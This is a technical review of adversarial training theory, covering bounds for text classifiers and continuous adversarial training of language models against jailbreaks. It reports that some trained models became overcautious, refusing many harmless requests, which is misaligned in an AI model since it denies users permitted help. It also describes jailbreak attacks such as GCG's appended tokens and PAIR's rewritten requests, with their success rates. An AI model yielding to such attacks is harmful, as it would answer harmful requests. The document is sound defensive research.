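If the loss is 1 for a text that some perturbation can flip and 0 otherwise, the last term is only about 0.08 for 2,500 examples at 95% confidence. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on C. A network flexible enough to produce any pattern of losses has C = ½, which makes the middle term 1, so the bound does not rule out misclassifying every new text.

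Yin and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, C is never smaller when an attacker can change every input by up to ε than it is without perturbations. C also grows with the number of inputs, unless training limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Such an attack can lower the score by ε times this sum. If only the Euclidean length of the weights is fixed, the sum can be as large as that length times the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 247 for an average film review in the data of Miyato and colleagues. The result supports penalties on absolute values, such as the growth bound matrix penalty for a convolutional network.

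For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove that the dependence on the number of inputs remains. Their upper bound covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it replaces the worst-case loss with a larger quantity that is easier to analyse. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that bounding the complexity of this substitute does not bound the gap between training and test performance under attack. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the existing bounds as too loose to be informative in many settings. As an example of how large the gap can be, Yin and colleagues cite an image classifier with 96% accuracy under attack on its training data and 47% on new images.

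A further difficulty for methods such as FreeLB is that the bound requires the true worst-case training loss, and a gradient search may find a smaller one. Interval bounds can replace the true worst-case loss, but only for small models.

The bound also doesn't explain why perturbation terms raise clean accuracy. Because the worst-case loss is at least as large as the clean loss, a limit on the worst-case loss also applies to the clean loss. But for the linear classifiers in Yin and colleagues' proof, both the training loss and C are at least as large with perturbations as without, so the resulting limit on clean error is never better than the one ordinary theory gives for the same model.

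## Theory of perturbed-embedding training in large language models

Large language models write text instead of choosing a category, and developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request that gets the model to answer it. Continuous adversarial training, the version of embedding-space adversarial training used for these models, defends against jailbreaks by perturbing the embeddings of harmful requests and training the model to still refuse them. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer what they call the first theoretical analysis of why this works.

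### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wanted to make adversarial training cheaper. An earlier method, R2D2, trained on actual jailbreak text, and finding each example took 2,570 passes through the model. A search in embedding space takes 20. Their algorithm, CAT, works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request with embeddings *s*, a refusal *y* ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer *h*.
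2. In ten gradient steps, search for the perturbation r that makes *h* most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce

−log p(y | s + r) + log p(h | s + r) − log p(a | u),

where *a* is a good answer to an ordinary request *u*. (The full loss also gives each term a weight.)

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves the model's usefulness, since a model trained only to refuse could end up refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit as p(h | s + r) approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues give almost no reward for reducing it beyond a cut-off.

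The table shows how often two attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests. GCG appends extra tokens to the request, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite it. MT-Bench rates ordinary conversation out of 10.

| Model | GCG: before | GCG: after CAT | PAIR: before | PAIR: after CAT | MT-Bench: before | MT-Bench: after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% | 5.8 | 4.6 |
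| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.3 | 6.0 |

CAT protected all four models against appended tokens but protected them unevenly against rewritten requests. It also made Phi-3-Mini overcautious. On 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, the share it answered fell from 97.5% to 65%.

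A control experiment suggests that the perturbations provide the protection. It used CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary requests because its loss penalises large changes to the model's original probabilities. Without perturbations, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B by 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. With perturbations found by a one-step search, it lowered the rate by 62.5 points. This is clearer evidence than most results for text classifiers, where defences that never perturb an input often did as well as those that do.

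The result still needs an explanation, because the inclusion argument does not apply to jailbreaks that append tokens. Appending tokens produces a longer sequence of embeddings, which lies outside every ball around the original request.

### In-context regression as a simplified language model

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Fu and Wang study a very simple case, linear regression. Each prompt has its own random hidden weight vector w. The prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ = w · xᵢ, and then a new input x_q whose label the model must predict. If w = (2, −1), for instance, the prompt might give the label 2 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), and the correct label for (1, 1) would be 1. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ.

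The model is a linear transformer, which has a single attention layer and no softmax. It first multiplies every input by a trainable embedding matrix E. Once training starts from suitable values, its prediction reduces to

ŷ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ (E xᵢ) · (A E x_q),

where the matrix A combines the trainable weights of the attention layer. The prediction is thus an average of the labels, in which an example counts for more if its embedding resembles that of the new input.

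Training perturbs the embeddings, replacing each E xᵢ with E xᵢ + rᵢ, where ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε. The attack at test time instead perturbs the last M inputs, replacing each xᵢ with xᵢ + δᵢ, where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ρ. The robust risk R is the average of ½(ŷ − y_q)² under the worst such attack, where y_q is the correct answer.

Fu and Wang argue that this resembles continuous adversarial training because a language model also embeds its tokens by matrix multiplication. Changing the inputs then corresponds to changing tokens, and the theory concerns whether training on perturbed embeddings protects against such changes.

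### How the radius enters the solution

The worst-case training loss has no convenient formula, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it, the surrogate loss. Under their assumption about the starting values, it simplifies to

2 × average of (ŷ − y_q)² + 2ε² Tr(Λ) × average of ‖A E x_q‖²,

where Tr(Λ), the trace of Λ, is the total variance of an input. The prediction's slope with respect to the embedding of example i is yᵢ A E x_q / N, so the second term penalises the squared slope. The theory is therefore a worked-out case of the sensitivity explanation, with ε² as the weight of the penalty.

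For a given E, the best A satisfies

Eᵀ A E = Eᵀ (E Γ Λ Eᵀ + Tr(Λ) ε² I)⁻¹ E Λ,

where I is the identity matrix and Γ = ((N + 1)/N) Λ + (Tr(Λ)/N) I. The radius appears inside an inverse, so a larger ε shrinks the model's predictions, much as ridge regression does.

The effect is easiest to see when each input is a single number with variance 1, E is a single number σ, and the prompt has very many examples. The model then predicts c times the correct answer, with

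c = σ² / (σ² + ε²).

At ε = 0 the prediction is exactly right. At ε = σ it is half the correct value.

In the general case, the theorem bounds the robust risk by

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The σᵢ are the singular values of E, which measure how much E stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O notation hides constant factors. The theorem requires the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound, since ε appears only in the denominator. Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why continuous adversarial training works.

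### Why a lower bound does not mean lower risk

An attack with M perturbations of length ρ can shift an average over N examples by an amount proportional to Mρ/N, so its contribution to the squared error should grow with M²ρ²/N². The proof omits a factor of M and gives Mρ²/N². Correcting this error does not change the role of ε.

The O(1) remainder is a more serious problem. The last lines of the proof show that it equals Tr(Λ). A model that has learned nothing and always predicts zero has a risk of ½Tr(Λ), which no attack can raise. Even with an infinite radius, the bound is therefore twice that model's risk.

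The bound falls as ε grows because the proof discards a term. The average of (ŷ − y_q)² equals the average of ŷ², plus the average of y_q², minus twice the average of ŷy_q, which measures how well the predictions agree with the answers. The proof shows that the average of ŷy_q is never negative and replaces it with zero, so this agreement does not lower the bound. Increasing ε then lowers the bound only by reducing the size of the predictions.

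The table shows the consequence in the single-number case. The weaker attack changes half the examples by up to 1, and the stronger attack changes all of them by up to 2. The bounds include the missing factor of M.

| Radius ε | c | Weaker attack: true risk | Weaker attack: bound | Stronger attack: true risk | Stronger attack: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 2.25 | 1.27 | 6.00 |
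| 0.5σ | 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.80 | 1.09 | 4.20 |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.31 | 0.84 | 2.25 |
| 2σ | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under the weaker attack, a larger radius lowers the bound while the true risk rises sixfold. Under the stronger attack, the true risk falls, but only towards 0.50, the risk of a model that ignores its prompt. With inputs of several dimensions, moderate shrinkage is the best response to some attacks, so perturbation training can bring a real benefit. The bound can't reflect this benefit because more shrinkage always lowers it.

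The inclusion argument applies to small attacks on this model, though not to jailbreaks that append tokens, and it gives a stronger result. An input change of length ρ moves an embedding by at most σ_max ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value of E. If ε is at least that large, the robust risk cannot exceed the worst-case training loss. In the single-number case with ρ = 0.3 and ε = 0.3σ, the robust risk is therefore at most 0.17, below 0.50.

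### The embedding matrix can cancel the radius

The formula for c depends only on the ratio of ε to σ, so doubling both leaves every prediction unchanged. The general solution also gives the same predictions if E and ε grow by the same factor. A larger radius therefore has an effect only if the embeddings do not grow in proportion.

The surrogate loss favours larger embeddings. When Fu and Wang derive the best A, they treat a remaining term as a constant, but that term contains E, which training also adjusts. In the single-number case, the lowest loss for a given σ is 2ε²/(σ² + ε²). With ε = 1, that is 1 for σ = 1 and about 0.02 for σ = 10. The loss keeps falling as σ grows, so no finite embedding is optimal, and in the limit the model behaves as if it had been trained without perturbations. Normalising the embeddings would prevent this.

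Real training probably doesn't go far in this direction. Fu and Wang trained for only 60 steps, and the average singular value of the embedding matrix changed by less than 2% in every model trained with the method they derived from the theorem. But the change was small because training was short and started from a pre-trained model, conditions the theorem does not describe.

The theory also leaves out much of what continuous adversarial training does. Its attacker tries to spoil a numerical prediction, whereas a jailbreak aims at a particular kind of answer, and the regression task has no equivalent of refusing. The model also lacks softmax attention, which can be extremely sensitive to its inputs. Experiments offer some reassurance about softmax attention. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) found that training on perturbed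 prompts also made eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers more robust on in-context regression, although it perturbed the examples themselves rather than their embeddings.

### Does a larger radius protect real models better?

The theorem's main prediction is easy to test, but the published evidence is unclear. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with several radii and measured the loss that GCG could reach, which is high when the attack fails. In the main text, they report that larger radii came with more robustness and less usefulness. In the appendix, they report the opposite, with GCG's loss falling from about 14.9 to nearly 0 as the radius ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 0 to about 0.39.

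They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This supports the idea that models robust to one attack tend to be robust to the other, but the p-value of 0.0075 suggests the correlation is based on four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma-2B.

Fu and Wang varied the radius ε from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Vicuna-7B, the usefulness of the CAT models dropped rapidly as ε grew. This fits the regression model, in which a larger radius worsens predictions on clean prompts.

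### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang used their bound to design a new method, ER-CAT, which adds the term

β Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

to the CAT loss. Here σ̄ is the average singular value of the language model's embedding matrix and β sets the weight. The term pulls large singular values down and small ones up. With ε = 1 and singular values of 2 and 0.5, the fraction Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) is 15.1. Making both values 1.25 reduces it to 1.4. But dividing the original values by ten reduces it to 0.002, so the bound favours small embeddings even more than even ones.

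The table compares the two methods on six models. Usefulness is the win rate on AlpacaEval, the test used for NEFTune, but with a correction for length. Attack success is the average over six attacks on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Usefulness: original | Usefulness: CAT | Usefulness: ER-CAT | Attack success: original | Attack success: CAT | Attack success: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
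| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% |

ER-CAT did not improve both robustness and usefulness on any model, although Fu and Wang conclude that it achieves a better trade-off between them. On Vicuna-7B, it recovered most of the usefulness lost under CAT, but all six attacks succeeded more often. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it gave better protection with a small loss of usefulness. Gemma-2B got slightly worse on both measures, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points of usefulness while its average attack success rose slightly.

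Fu and Wang changed the weight on the refusal part of the loss as well as the training method, using 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight should by itself make a model more useful and easier to attack, which is the pattern on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. To separate the two changes, they would need to run CAT with a weight of 0.1.

Varying β between 0.2 and 1 also did not reveal what the new term does, because the results for Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B rose and fell without a trend. Fu and Wang suspect that the cause is the optimiser, AdamW, which rescales gradients. They could be right if the new term dominates the gradient of the embedding matrix, because rescaling would then cancel most of the effect of β. They report no result for β = 0, which would have shown how the models behave without the term.

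Other settings mattered about as much as the method. Fu and Wang relaxed Xhonneux and colleagues' cut-offs, which raised the usefulness of the CAT version of Vicuna-7B from 23.6% to 36.7% but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 52.5% to 45.7%. The new term did make the singular values more even, but Fu and Wang say the change may have been too small. The experiment therefore gives little evidence for or against the theory.

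Later papers have nevertheless treated the theorem as an explanation. For example, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites it to justify perturbing embeddings.

### Short training suffixes

Fu and Wang built on an earlier analysis of training with real tokens. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used the same regression task and linear attention but had no embedding matrix. Their attacker appends M perturbed examples to N clean ones. If training uses M_train of them and the test attack uses M_test, their bound on the robust risk contains the term

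O( N² × M_test² / M_train⁴ ).

The term stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. They conclude that training on suffixes of length √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M, so an attack four times as long would need a training suffix only twice as long.

The factor N² undermines that conclusion. With 100 clean examples, a test suffix of 64 and a training suffix of 8, the fraction M_test²/M_train⁴ is 1, but the whole term is 10,000. Reducing the term to 1 would require a training suffix of 80 examples, which is longer than the attack. In general, the training suffix would need √(N × M_test) examples, which is shorter than the attack only when the attack is longer than the clean prompt. The square-root rule keeps the bound from growing but does not make it small. The full bound also includes a remainder of 2Tr(Λ), which is four times the risk of always predicting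 zero.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They trained five language models against GCG with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success of all the suffix attacks by at least 30%, even when the attack suffixes had 120 tokens. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

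GCG's success rate also correlated with √M_test / M_train, with a coefficient above 0.7 for every model. For attacks not used in training, the correlation was often weak or absent, in some cases because those attacks almost never succeeded. This kind of correlation shows that longer training suffixes strengthen the defence and longer attack suffixes weaken it, but many other formulas that increase with M_test and decrease with M_train would also correlate. Comparing the square root with other powers of M_test would test the square-root rule itself.

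### Robustness that carries over to new tasks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki proved in 2025 that adversarial pre-training can make a one-layer linear transformer robust on tasks it has never seen, with only clean examples in the prompt. According to Fu and Wang, such models give more weight to robust features, the parts of the input that a small perturbation cannot easily reverse. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) notes that the proof assumes a restricted kind of data and bounds only the expected margin, the amount by which the correct label outscores the alternatives. The proof therefore does not guarantee any particular accuracy under attack.

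The newer paper removes these limits for linear transformers with enough layers. The task is to classify inputs from two Gaussian distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker can shift the new input by up to a fixed radius smaller than the length of μ. Kumano proves that suitable parameters bring the error within about 1/N of the lowest any classifier could achieve under this attack. In the limit of unlimited data, adversarial pre-training reaches that lowest error, but ordinary pre-training does not.

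The proof shows what the robust model does differently. Without an attacker, the best classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. With one, it uses

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where τ grows with the radius. Suppose that one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first, because it varies so little. At a radius of 0.13, τ is 0.1 and the two weights become equal. The error rate under attack falls from 31% to 18%, while the error rate on clean inputs rises from 8% to 14%.

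This result is stronger than Fu and Wang's bound because it compares the trained model with the best possible one. It assumes unlimited data, so there is nothing to overfit, and in this setting robustness lowers clean accuracy. The gains in clean accuracy from perturbation terms therefore probably depend on limited data, as the larger gains on small datasets also suggest. But Kumano perturbs the inputs themselves, in a model with no embedding matrix, so the theorem does not explain how robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to changed words.

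### Giving more weight to the hardest requests

CAT averages the losses of different requests, so a few requests that remain easy to exploit hardly affect the result. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead minimise the highest average loss that reweighting the requests could produce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and equal ones must stay below a limit.

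With that measure, the problem has a convenient solution. Apart from a term that depends on the limit, the loss becomes

t × log( average of exp(Lᵢ / t) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on request i and t controls how strongly hard requests count. Take two requests with losses of 1 and 3. At t = 10 they receive 45% and 55% of the weight, and the combined loss is 2.05, close to the ordinary average of 2. At t = 1 they receive 12% and 88%, and the combined loss is 2.43. Their method, WARDEN, adjusts t during training.

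WARDEN helped most where the method it was added to had left a model vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate of four types of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% when added to CAPO, and from 10.0% to about 5.7% when added to CAT. One version of WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama-3-8B, but that model then answered only 65% of harmless requests.

The mathematics explains why WARDEN concentrates on hard requests, but not why perturbing their embeddings protects against jailbreaks, since WARDEN does not change how perturbations are found. The "worst case" in its objective covers only new weightings of the training requests, so it gives no guarantee about an attack that training never produced. Zhang and colleagues leave the question of why perturbing embeddings protects against jailbreaks to Fu and Wang, whose analysis they say sheds light on it.
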